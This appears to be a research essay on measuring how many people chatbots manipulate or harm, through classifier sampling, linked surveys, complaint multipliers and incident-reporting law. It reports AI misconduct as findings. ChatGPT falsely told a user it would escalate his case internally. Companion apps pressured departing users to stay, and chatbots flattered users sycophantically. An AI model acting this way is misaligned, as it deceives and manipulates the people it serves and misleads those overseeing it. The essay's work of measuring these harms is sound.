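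Logs from confirmed victims can help test whether a classifier misses cases. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT had persuaded Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to him. This is encouraging, but the transcript was unusually long, so the tools had many messages to flag. They might miss a user whom ChatGPT misled in a single evening.

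In the same transcript, when Brooks realized what had happened and said that OpenAI needed to know, ChatGPT falsely claimed that it was going to "escalate this conversation internally". Developers could search their logs for such attempts to report a problem. This would identify people who noticed the harm and blamed the chatbot, but whose complaints never reached anyone.

### Reading more of the suspicious conversations

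Suppose a developer has a million conversations, about 600 of which contain a manipulative reply, and reviewers have time to read 4,000. If they choose the 4,000 at random, they can expect to find two or three manipulative replies, and could easily find none or five. If they read only conversations that a classifier has flagged, they will find many more, but learn nothing about the cases the classifier missed.

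They can get the benefits of both by dividing the conversations into groups according to the classifier's score, reading a larger share of the suspicious ones, and then weighting each group by its true size:

**prevalence = sum over all groups of (group's share of conversations × share of real cases among those read)**

| Classifier score | Conversations | Read | Real cases found | Each one stands for | Estimated cases |
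|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 2 | 500 |
| Medium | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Low | 979,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 653 | 0 |

The estimate is 600 cases, or 0.06%. The margin of error for the high and medium groups together is only about 65 cases either way. The reviewers' judgments replace the classifier's results, so the developer doesn't need to know the classifier's specificity.

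The low group still makes the total uncertain. A single real case in the reviewers' sample from that group would have represented 653 conversations and more than doubled the estimate. The reviewers found none, but the group could still contain up to about 1,960 cases. The method therefore gives a reliable estimate of the cases that the classifier scores as at least somewhat suspicious, but a much less precise upper limit on the total. Reading 15,000 low-scoring conversations without finding a case would lower the limit for the low group to about 200.

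A developer can also use other signs of risk to move conversations out of the low group, leaving fewer harmful ones in it. In the Claude study, about one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, and distortion was more common in those conversations. Reviewers could read extra conversations with vulnerable users, even when the classifier did not flag Claude's replies.

Weighting also matters for validation. Sharma and colleagues deliberately included extra severe cases in their 50 conversations. This was sensible, since a random 50 would probably have contained none, but it means the agreement figures of 74% and 96% describe that mix rather than ordinary traffic.

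### Distress is not the same as harm

OpenAI's weekly figures from October 2025 describe the state of ChatGPT's users rather than its replies. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Of these, 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, showed heightened emotional attachment, with some overlap between the groups.

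Many of these people would have been in distress even without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. In one sample exchange that OpenAI published, a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT tells the user that no outside force can do that, then suggests calming exercises and people to talk to. This user would count toward the 0.07% even though the chatbot behaved well. But someone whom a chatbot talks into a bad investment might show no distress.

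To estimate how many of these distressed users are harmed, an analyst would need to know how often ChatGPT responds badly to them and what happens to them afterward. OpenAI said an update reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% in difficult mental health conversations and by about 80% in cases of emotional reliance, but it didn't say how common such replies had been. In OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the updated model met the company's standards 92% of the time and the previous version 27%, but those rates don't represent ordinary use.

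When OpenAI had psychiatrists, psychologists and other doctors judge whether replies in these areas were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If all of them were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, each would be right about 82% to 87% of the time. Labels that unreliable can't show whether a classifier has the very low rate of false alarms that rare harms require. Clinicians would probably agree more often about ordinary conversations, and several could discuss each disputed case. The agreement rates are for judgments of ChatGPT's replies, so they don't show how accurately OpenAI identified users with signs of psychosis, and OpenAI published no figure for that.

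That accuracy matters because OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch enough real cases. Even a tiny error rate per message can produce a much higher error rate per user, because each user sends many messages. If the system wrongly flagged one message in 200,000 and a typical user sent 100 messages a week, about 0.05% of users would be falsely flagged in any given week, which would account for most of the 0.07%.

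### Newer figures from the laboratories

OpenAI doesn't appear to have updated these rates. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million and describes new safety features and evaluation methods, but gives no new figures for how many users show signs of distress.

A newer Anthropic study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), measured a related behavior, sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or praise. Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. Roughly 38,000 of these were requests for personal guidance, and an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. When users pushed back against Claude's answer, the rate was 18%, twice as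 high as when they didn't.

The 9% is about 3,400 conversations, or 0.5% of the 639,000. That is about seven times the rate of severe reality distortion in the December study, but the difference doesn't show a worsening trend, because agreeing too readily that a user's partner is in the wrong is a much lower threshold than confirming a delusion. Keeping one conversation per user stops heavy users from dominating the sample, but it also leaves out each user's other conversations, so the sample doesn't show what share of users ever received a sycophantic reply.

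When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the beginnings of relationship conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, it was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Since the models improve this quickly, a measured rate may be out of date within a year.

### Audits that need no logs

Researchers outside the companies can pose as users and record what a chatbot says, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps. Their average of 37.4% manipulative replies to a goodbye conceals large differences between apps:

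| App | Manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish (wellness app) | 0% |

The 37.4% is an average that weights the first five apps equally, regardless of how many people use each. Depending on which apps are most popular, the share of all goodbyes that get a manipulative reply could be from 13.5% to 59%, even if the apps treated every user exactly as they treated the researchers. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About one in eight described physically restraining the user, such as by grabbing their arm.

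These figures measure exposure in a situation that the researchers chose. They don't measure harm or show how many users the apps manipulate. The people who chat longest are the most likely to say goodbye, so they are also the most likely to receive such a reply. In a follow-up experiment with 1,161 people, the most effective tactic was a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say. It kept people in the conversation for an average of 98 seconds after their goodbye, compared with 16 seconds after a neutral reply. A single delay of that length is a small loss, but it might matter to someone who experiences it several times a day.

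Simulated users like the ones in this audit can distort the results. In the DeepMind experiments, Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative cues in 30.3% of the model's replies when they told the model to use such cues, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a persuasive goal. Both rates were higher when another model played the user, probably because simulated users behave differently from real ones. An audit can therefore rank apps better than it predicts what their customers experience.

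Audits can also reveal problems that don't show up in any single conversation. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) describes a test in which a user states a preference and asks for everyday advice, then states the opposite preference in a new conversation. If the chatbot reverses its position to match, it was probably telling the user what they wanted to hear. Chatbots reversed their position between 5% and 56% of the time, depending on the model, and more capable models did so less often. Someone who read only one of the two conversations in the logs might think the advice was reasonable.

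Researchers can also get logs without going through developers by asking users for them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzed conversations from people who had been through a delusional spiral. In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot told the user that they or their ideas were very important. Because the study looked at people who had already been harmed, this figure describes spirals but can't show how common they are. It could still help developers write better classifiers, since a pattern that appears in more than a third of the chatbot's messages should be easy to detect.

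### What the logs leave out

Conversation logs don't record what users do afterward. A transcript may show that Claude drafted an angry message to the user's sister, but not whether the user sent it or whether the two still speak. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and proposes interviewing people after they receive guidance. Users may also not feel regret until months later, when the developer may have deleted the conversation.

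Each company sees only a user's conversations with its own chatbot. In the Claude study, some people who believed they had a cosmic mission cited other chatbots' answers as further proof. Each developer might rate its own conversations with such a person as moderate, even though together they were severe. If several developers then combined their counts of affected users, they would count that person several times.

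The screening rules can also exclude victims. The Claude study's screen dropped conversations in which the user had malicious intent. A user who has come to believe that the neighbors are spying on them and starts planning revenge could be excluded for that reason.

Manipulation is hardest to find when it looks like ordinary help. A classifier might have labeled a single conversation from the basic income experiment as a discussion of economics, and in the e-book experiment, a recommendation for a sponsored title could look the same as an honest one. A developer would have a better chance of detecting such steering by comparing thousands of conversations, for example to check whether the chatbot recommends some products far more often than users' requests would explain. This could reveal the steering and roughly how many extra sales it caused, but not which customers would otherwise have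 bought something else.

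## Combining the sources into one estimate

Conversation logs and surveys miss different things, so researchers can check each against the other if both cover the same people. To build such a linked sample, they get users' consent to match their survey answers with labels from their conversation logs. This is probably the best available way to estimate how many people a single chatbot harms, although no published study appears to have used it for manipulation.

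### How a linked sample works

A developer runs a classifier over, say, six months of conversations and flags the accounts in which it finds a manipulative reply. Researchers, preferably from outside the company, randomly sample users from both the flagged and the unflagged accounts and send them all the same invitation to a neutrally worded survey, which also asks whom they told. Trained readers then judge the answers without knowing which accounts the classifier flagged.

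Suppose the chatbot has 10 million users and the classifier flags 100,000 of them:

| | Users | Respondents | Describe harm | Each one stands for | Estimated number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100,000 | 2,000 | 600 (30%) | 50 | 30,000 |
| Unflagged | 9,900,000 | 20,000 | 40 (0.2%) | 495 | 19,800 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 22,000 | 640 | | 49,800 |

The margin of error comes from

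**standard error = √(sum over both groups of N² × p × (1 − p) / n)**

where N is the number of users in a group, p is the share of respondents who describe harm, and n is the number of respondents. Here the standard error is about 3,300, so the estimate is 49,800 harmed users, plus or minus 6,500. That margin covers only chance in who ended up in the sample.

A simple random sample of 22,000 users would have a margin of error of about 9,300, and reducing that to 6,500 would take about 46,000 respondents. The classifier therefore halves the number of people to survey. It can't reduce that number much further, because about 90% of the remaining variance comes from the unflagged group.

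The unflagged group is also the weak point because its estimate of 19,800 harmed users is based on just 40 respondents. If 0.1% of unflagged users say yes by mistake and the readers believe them, those mistakes will account for 20 of the 40 respondents and half of the group's total. The same error rate among flagged users would add only about two mistaken yeses to 600. Forty cases are few enough for the readers to look up each conversation, with the respondent's permission, and check whether the chatbot said what the respondent remembers.

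### Reporting rates, denials and missed cases

Suppose the developer and the regulator together have valid complaints from 250 of the harmed users. The reporting rate is then 250 / 49,800, or 0.5%, and the multiplier is about 200. Raval's comparison of complaints with customer lists is similar, but its denominator is everyone on a list rather than people harmed. The complaint records are needed because, at a rate of 0.5%, only about three of the 640 survey respondents who described harm would have complained, too few to estimate the reporting rate. The survey is better at measuring common responses, such as telling a friend.

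The linked sample can also give a separate reporting rate for each type of harm. If 5,000 of the harmed users lost money and 150 of them complained, their reporting rate is 3% and the multiplier is 33. If the other 44,800 made 100 complaints, their rate is 0.2% and the multiplier is 448.

The flagged group also allows a known-victim check, which measures how many people don't report an event that appears in their logs. Suppose the logs of 1,000 respondents contain a companion chatbot's plea to stay, and 750 of these people report one in the survey. The other quarter have forgotten the plea, never noticed it, or don't want to mention it. The share of harmed users who don't report may be lower, since people remember an event better when it harmed them.

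Finally, the survey reveals cases that the classifier missed. In the example, 40% of harmed users are in the unflagged group, so the classifier catches 60% of them. If half of the yes answers in the unflagged group are mistaken, it catches 75%. Developers would struggle to find these missed cases by reading low-scoring conversations at random, but with the survey they can read the conversations of unflagged users who reported harm. The survey still doesn't reveal cases that both the classifier and the user missed.

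### Studies that have joined logs to surveys

The closest existing design is in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers showed a pop-up with 11 questions to a random group of ChatGPT voice mode users and to a group of "power users", who had each been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. They linked the answers to the users' accounts. Automated classifiers labeled conversations for signs such as seeking emotional support, and no person read them.

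Power users who called ChatGPT a friend tended to have more conversations with these signs, so the survey answers and the conversation labels partly agreed. But the researchers joined the two only for about 400 power users whose conversations were mostly in English. They analyzed the random group's answers only in aggregate, so the joined data can't show how common anything is among ordinary users. The paper also doesn't say how many people saw the pop-up, which appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while voice mode had started out on phones.

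In a second study, the same team gave recruits ChatGPT accounts to use every day for 28 days and compared their conversations with their answers to regular questionnaires. Participants received $100 for finishing.

Researchers outside chatbot companies have to ask users for their chat histories. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had people request their data from OpenAI under European privacy law, then paid them $5 for their conversations and $2 for a survey. They accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which excludes anyone who tried a chatbot briefly and left after a bad experience. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked people how they used AI for personal questions, then had them upload their histories to a tool that measured this use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*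 combined a survey with chats from people who already believed a chatbot had harmed them.

| Study | What the researchers joined | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues, pop-up | Survey answers and account labels | 4,076 replies, about 400 people in the joined analysis |
| Phang and colleagues, 28 days | Questionnaires and conversations | 981 of 2,539 recruits finished (39%) |
| Cheng and colleagues | Self-reports and labels from full histories | 52 of 139 eligible people (37%) |
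| Zhang and colleagues | Survey and selected chats | 237 of 1,131 respondents (21%) |
| Karnam and colleagues | Survey and full histories | 300 people |
| *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* | Survey and uploaded chats | 19 people with usable logs |

Most of these people had signed up for paid research, so a developer writing to ordinary users should probably expect a lower response rate. A sixth project, *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, but linked them only to the donors' age and gender.

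Comparing a survey with logs is much less informative when the logs come from different people. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) unintentionally demonstrates this with a mildly embarrassing behavior, using AI to help complete paid online studies. When asked directly, 11.3% of workers admitted having done it at least once. A list experiment gave 14.2%, a difference that could be chance. But in the ChatGPT histories of 408 other workers, the share was 68.4%.

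Much of that gap may have causes other than lying. All 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63% of the people surveyed. Even if only weekly users had ever done it, the rate in the logs would translate to about 43% of the survey group, still nearly four times the share who admitted it. The 408 workers had also completed about 1,750 studies each, and one long-forgotten use or one classifier error was enough to count a worker as having done it. If the researchers had surveyed the same 408 people, they could have seen who denied something that was in their logs.

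### Refusal, consent and distress

The people who feel most ashamed may be the least willing to take part. Sehgal and colleagues asked 767 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories to donate their work records as well, and 425 agreed. Those who declined used ChatGPT about as much each day as those who agreed. This is mildly reassuring, but people who use a chatbot equally often can still differ greatly in what they want to hide.

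A developer is in a better position, because it has labels for everyone it invites. Suppose 22% of flagged users respond overall, but only 10% of those with the most serious flags do. Analysts can then give more weight to the respondents with the most serious flags. The weighting doesn't help if, among users with the same flag, the more ashamed ones always refuse.

Researchers should ask for separate consent to the survey, to linking it with account labels, and to having a person read a conversation, because someone who refuses the last may accept the others. Cheng and colleagues built a tool that let people inspect a file of labels, without conversation text, before deciding whether to share it. Consent is harder to handle with a linked sample, because the developer has to classify conversations before it can ask anyone's permission. Phang and colleagues limited the intrusion by keeping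 only the labels for analysis, and they argue that users should opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being.

An invitation can itself harm a user who believes that the company is watching them, because they may take "you have been selected" as proof. Sending the same message to unflagged users helps. In the example, ten out of eleven recipients would be unflagged if both groups respond equally often, so the message can truthfully say that most recipients were chosen without regard to anything they wrote.

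Showing people what the classifier found is riskier. One participant in the study by Cheng and colleagues "felt a little gross" on learning how often they had asked AI what to do. Someone who learns that a companion chatbot has been manipulating them for months could feel much worse. Researchers might show labels only to people who ask, and leave out anyone who seems to be in acute crisis. They should then count the people they left out as missing, not as unharmed.

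### When the user is content and the raters are not

Suppose trained raters read the conversations of all 2,000 flagged respondents and disagree with many of them about whether harm occurred:

| | User describes harm | User describes no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Raters find probable harm | 500 | 700 |
| Raters find no harm | 100 | 700 |

The users' own accounts, scaled up to all 100,000 flagged users, give an estimate of 30,000 people harmed. The raters' judgments give 60,000, and counting only the cases where users and raters agree there was harm gives 25,000. These estimates differ by far more than the sampling error.

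Users' contentment alone doesn't settle whether they were harmed. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated potentially harmful conversations more favorably than average, and people may not know their own habits. Only 12 of the 52 participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues correctly named the role in which they used AI most. After seeing an analysis of their own histories, 92% agreed it was accurate. But 25 of the 52 then said they used AI about as much as they wanted, and 23 said they used it too much. Raters who treated heavy reliance as harmful in itself would overrule the informed judgment of about half the participants.

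When raters and users disagree, whose judgment should count depends on the question. Raters should decide whether the chatbot deceived the user or exploited their judgment, because the evidence is in the transcript. The user's account can establish what happened afterward, though a bank statement or medical record is better. The user should usually decide whether the outcome was bad, because that depends on what they value. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues consider deferring to a chatbot harmful only if it leads to false beliefs or to judgments and actions that don't reflect the person's own values.

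Someone who left a partner on a companion chatbot's advice, knew the relevant facts and is glad they left shouldn't count as harmed just because the raters would have stayed. But users who are content only because the chatbot told them something false should count. For example, someone may be delighted with a worthless investment because a chatbot called it guaranteed, but they have already lost the money. Researchers can sometimes test whether a user's contentment depends on a false belief by telling them the truth and asking again, as Salvi and colleagues did with their book buyers.

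That test fails for a user with a delusion, who may not accept the truth. For *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), clinicians read 185 accounts of harm collected by a support group. They found a loss of insight, meaning that the person could not recognize their beliefs as a symptom, in 22% of first-hand accounts and 60% of those from relatives, friends and others. The second-hand accounts may describe more severe cases, but people without insight are also unlikely to report that they lack it. For these users, a relative's or doctor's account may be better evidence than their own.

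Raters make mistakes too. The clinicians agreed in 71% of reports on whether delusions were present. Their kappa was only 0.52, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They worked from short written accounts, and full transcripts might make the task easier. Still, at least two raters should agree before a study overrules a person's account of their own life.

In the example, researchers could publish all three figures: 25,000 cases that both users and raters consider harmful, 35,000 that only raters do, and 5,000 that only users do. The main estimate would include users who don't think they were harmed only if they had a harm that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as lost money or a hospital stay.

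### Bounds for people who didn't answer

The estimate of 49,800 assumes that people who ignored the invitation were harmed as often as those who answered. Manski bounds, named after the economist Charles Manski, drop that assumption and give the lowest and highest possible totals. If 20% of the people invited from each group responded, the total ranges from about 10,000 if none of the others were harmed to about 8 million if all of them were.

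The upper limit is useless, but the lower one may be enough to justify an investigation. It requires no assumption about the people who didn't respond, although it does assume that the respondents' answers are correct. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests using Manski's bounds when testing risk models against incident databases, which probably also omit most cases.

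The range narrows considerably if we make the modest assumption that people who didn't respond were harmed between half and twice as often as those who did. The total is then between 30,000 and 90,000 with a response rate of 20%, or between 40,000 and 70,000 with a response rate of 60%. Sending out four times as many invitations would halve the sampling error but wouldn't narrow this range. Researchers would do better to spend the money on raising the response rate through reminders, payments and a choice of ways to respond.

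### Varying the assumptions

Sensitivity analysis changes the doubtful assumptions and recalculates the result. The table does this for two kinds of wrong answer, using the correction for imperfect tests and applying the same error rates to flagged and unflagged users:

| Unharmed users who say yes | No harmed users deny it | 25% deny it | 50% deny it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 66,000 | 100,000 |
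| 0.1% | 40,000 | 53,000 | 80,000 |
| 0.2% | 30,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |

The bottom row assumes the worst case for mistaken yeses, in which every yes in the unflagged group is an error. There is no such limit on denial, so the total could be higher than any figure in the table.

The table also shows which uncertainties matter for a decision. A regulator that would act if a chatbot harmed more than 25,000 people can act now, since every figure is above that. A regulator with a threshold of 60,000 needs to know how many harmed users deny being harmed, so it should pay for a better known-victim check. A survey question about an app that doesn't exist would help researchers decide which row is most realistic.

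### Adding sources with known biases

A Bayesian analysis combines sources by treating each as a range of plausible totals and giving narrower ranges more weight. One convenient way to express a range, which Mengesha and colleagues use, is an uncertainty factor u. If u is 2, there is a 95% chance that the true number lies between half and twice the estimate. Assuming that the errors are independent and that the analyst starts with no strong view of the total, the combined estimate is

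**log(combined estimate) = sum of w × log(estimate) / sum of w, where w = 1 / (log u)²**

Suppose the linked sample gives an estimate of 50,000 harmed users, uncertain by a factor of 2 after allowing for refusals and wrong answers. Another team compares a complaint list with a support group's members and estimates 10,000 from the overlap, uncertain by a factor of 1.6. The formula then gives about 17,000, with a range from 11,000 to 25,000. That result is precise but wrong because it treats the overlap estimate as a count of all harmed users, even though people who never blamed the chatbot are on neither list.

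The analyst therefore has to include a judgment about the bias. Suppose the lists could reach about a quarter of the harmed users, a guess that could be off by a factor of 2.5 either way. The overlap estimate then implies a total of 40,000 people, which could be off by a factor of 2.8 either way. Combining it with the linked sample gives about 47,000, with a range of 26,000 to 83,000.

The linked sample alone gave a range of 25,000 to 100,000, so the second source helped only a little. A second source helps less when it misses the same people as the first. Neither source here reaches users who never noticed what happened, and averaging the two doesn't correct for that. If two sources still disagree strongly after the corrections, the analyst has probably misjudged at least one of the biases and should find out which before publishing a combined figure.

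### When a trend is more reliable than a total

Estimates can be far too low and still show correctly whether harm is rising. If a method always finds 40% of the people harmed, it will find 20,000 out of 50,000 one year and 24,000 out of 60,000 the next, which gives the correct increase of 20% even though both totals are too low. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare periods, and they stress that the method has to stay the same.

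The errors cancel only if they grow and shrink with the true number. Suppose a survey finds every case but also picks up 10,000 mistaken yeses each year. If the number of people harmed falls from 40,000 to 20,000, the survey's estimate falls from 50,000 to 30,000, a drop of 40% instead of 50%. Most mistaken yeses come from people who weren't harmed, so they don't decline when harm does. When the harm is rare, they can hide most of an improvement.

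Mengesha and colleagues also simulated the uncertainty in their figures on chatbots and self-harm. In 59% of the simulations, relevant conversations became more common but less likely to go badly between 2024 and 2025. Another 32% were inconclusive, and in 10% the conversations became both more common and more harmful. The simulation may overstate the uncertainty, because it draws each year's errors independently even though some errors affect both years. But it doesn't account for any change in how often users bring up suicide, which the researchers assumed was constant.

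Publicity can distort a trend even in a linked sample. Suppose the share of flagged respondents who describe harm rises from 30% one year to 36% the next because a television documentary helped more of them recognize what happened. The estimate rises by 6,000 people, although the chatbot's behavior hasn't changed. Researchers could check for this by having raters judge conversations from both years without knowing which year each came from. If the raters see no change but users report more harm, greater awareness is a likely reason.

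A new classifier is a simpler problem because the developer can run the old and new versions on the same month of conversations and measure the difference, much as the US crime survey ran its old and redesigned questionnaires side by side. The group of people whose conversations are available can also change, which may explain part of the rise that Sharma and colleagues saw in rated conversations.

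Changes to the chatbot are harder to deal with because they can alter the classifier's accuracy even when the classifier stays the same. If an update makes a companion hint at a secret instead of begging users to stay, the results from a classifier built to find begging will show a large but false improvement. People need to read a new sample of flagged and unflagged conversations after every major update, and the developer should start a new series if the classifier's accuracy has changed too much to correct for.

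## What developers and regulators can each do

A linked sample needs conversation logs, survey answers and complaint records, and no single organization holds all of them. Developers have the logs, their users' contact details and their own support tickets, but each has data only on its own product and has reasons to prefer a low estimate of harm. Regulators receive complaints about many companies, can pay for surveys and can compel companies to answer questions, but they rarely have logs.

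### Who can run which method

| Method | Developer alone | Regulator alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up complaints | Can measure the reporting rate for its own support desk | Has to borrow a rate from another product or from fraud research | Can measure how many affected users complained to either |
| Surveys | Reaches current users | Reaches former users too, through a household survey | Can check answers against logs |
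| Overlapping lists | Has only its own list | Can compare complaints with a support group's or clinic's list | Can compare complaints with support tickets |
| Conversation logs | Can classify them, but checks its own work | Needs a legal order or the developer's consent | Can have outsiders test the classifier |
| Posing as users | Can test its own chatbot before release | Can test every chatbot in the same way | Little to gain |

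Without a developer's help, a regulator's best option is probably a household survey. It covers every chatbot at once and includes people who have deleted their chatbot, but it misses anyone who didn't notice anything wrong. A developer can find some of those people in its logs, but can't see what happened to them afterward.

### What developers have to report

Several new laws make developers report incidents. None of those below appears to require an estimate of how many users a chatbot has manipulated, and most would not require a report when a manipulated user suffered no physical injury.

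| Law | Status in December 2026 | What companies report | Does it cover a manipulated user with no physical injury? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | In force, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Rarely, since most chatbots aren't high-risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force since August 2025 | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | Only if the harm is serious |
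| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts in 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | No |
| California's SB 243 | In force, with annual reports from July 2027 | Referrals to crisis services | Only if the user also seemed suicidal |
| Other state chatbot laws | Varies | Often safety metrics and adverse incidents | Depends on each state's definitions |

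The EU AI Act's *Article 73* gives the provider of a high-risk system 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, or 10 days if someone died. Article 72 requires providers to monitor such systems after release. Both duties took effect on August 2, 2026, according to *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, Articles 72 and 73 probably apply to few systems. Even afterward, they will rarely cover a companion app or a general assistant, because neither is on the list.

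The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), includes death, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. In the European Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on Article 73, serious harm to health includes life-threatening illness, impairment of the body or a stay in hospital, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Delusions that put a user in hospital would therefore count, but giving up friends would not. Losing savings might count as "serious harm to property", though the Act doesn't define the phrase.

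Article 55 is more relevant to chatbots because it covers the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the code's 15-day reporting deadline applies to serious harm to health, "mental and/or physical", and to breaches of fundamental rights. A severe mental breakdown could count even without a physical injury, but a purchase that a chatbot steered someone into almost certainly wouldn't.

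The code also commits developers to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users a clear way to report them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess, although it defines this as manipulation that targets large populations or powerful decision-makers. Developers report the results for each model to the Commission's AI Office. According to the code's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, each report should include test results and sample outputs, with an update at least every six months for a company's most capable models unless little has changed. These reports could show how manipulative a model is in tests, but not how many people it has harmed. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither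 the code nor Article 72 specifies how to analyze the monitoring data, and that nobody has to combine or publish the incident reports.

US laws on the most advanced AI are narrower. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It covers deception only when a model deceives its own developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A chatbot could trick a million users out of $2,000 each without triggering a report, unless a court treated the conversations as one incident.

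State chatbot laws come closer to requiring a count of people harmed. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, found that states had passed 16 of these laws in 2026 by the end of July, several of them modeled on California's SB 243. SB 243 requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for conversations about suicide, and operators will have to report how often they refer users to crisis services. That number will include many people whom the chatbot treated well, and it will omit a user whom a companion app persuaded to drop their friends, unless that user also mentioned suicide.

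JCOTS suggests that Virginia require an annual report on users' complaints and a visible way to report harmful conversations. It also suggests collecting data from public mental health services on crises linked to digital harms. If both sources kept enough detail to match people, the state would have two of the lists it needs to estimate the number of people harmed from the overlap between lists. China has required generative AI services since 2023 to give users a way to report problems, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025).

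### What regulators can demand

Regulators can investigate manipulative chatbots without waiting for incident reports. In Europe, the AI Office now supervises most chatbots whose developer also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The July amendments to the EU's AI Act let the Office inspect a company's data, order the company to preserve records, and appoint outside auditors. A company that defies a formal order can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income. The Office could use these powers to enforce the Act's ban on manipulative techniques, which covers significant psychological or financial harm as well as physical injury. National authorities, which may have less expertise, supervise companion apps built on another company's model.

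In the United States, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI in September 2025 to explain how they evaluate the safety of companion chatbots. Orders of this kind can require written answers to specific questions, so the FTC could have asked every company for the same count over the same period. It doesn't appear to have published any findings. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and didn't report on them until September 2024.

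The FTC has since opened a separate investigation. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that on October 14, 2026, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The investigation was prompted partly by unreleased models that hacked websites, so it may reveal little about manipulated users. The FTC is also gathering evidence for a possible lawsuit, and much of it may stay confidential. Also on October 14, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about ChatGPT's safety. That case could make internal figures public, though lawyers rarely choose documents to be statistically representative.

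Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request unpublished data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society, including serious harm to mental well-being, even without physical injury. They apply through a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

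The main obstacle is that the law covers only services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. That excludes most companion apps, where manipulation may be most common. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, but a designation based on search might not give researchers access to every kind of conversation. Researchers would probably have more success asking for weekly totals and classifier test results than for transcripts.

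### The developer that looks hardest appears worst

Suppose two developers each have 10 million users, and each chatbot has sent manipulative replies to 50,000 of them. The first developer's classifier finds 60% of those users, and the second's finds 15%. If neither classifier raises false alarms, the first developer reports 30,000 affected users and the second reports 7,500. Newspapers would conclude that the first chatbot is four times as manipulative as the second.

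A careful company may be penalized for improving. If it reduces the number of affected users to 40,000 and improves its classifier to find 90% of them, its published figure will rise from 30,000 to 36,000.

OpenAI's own statement about suicidal thinking among its users helped inflate the tally of harms that Mengesha and colleagues drew from the AI Incident Database, whereas a company that published nothing would not have added to it. The law can also discourage companies from looking for harm, because the deadlines in Article 73 start when a company becomes aware of an incident. Regulators have biases too. An agency may welcome a high figure when it is asking for a bigger budget, or a low one when it has just announced a successful crackdown.

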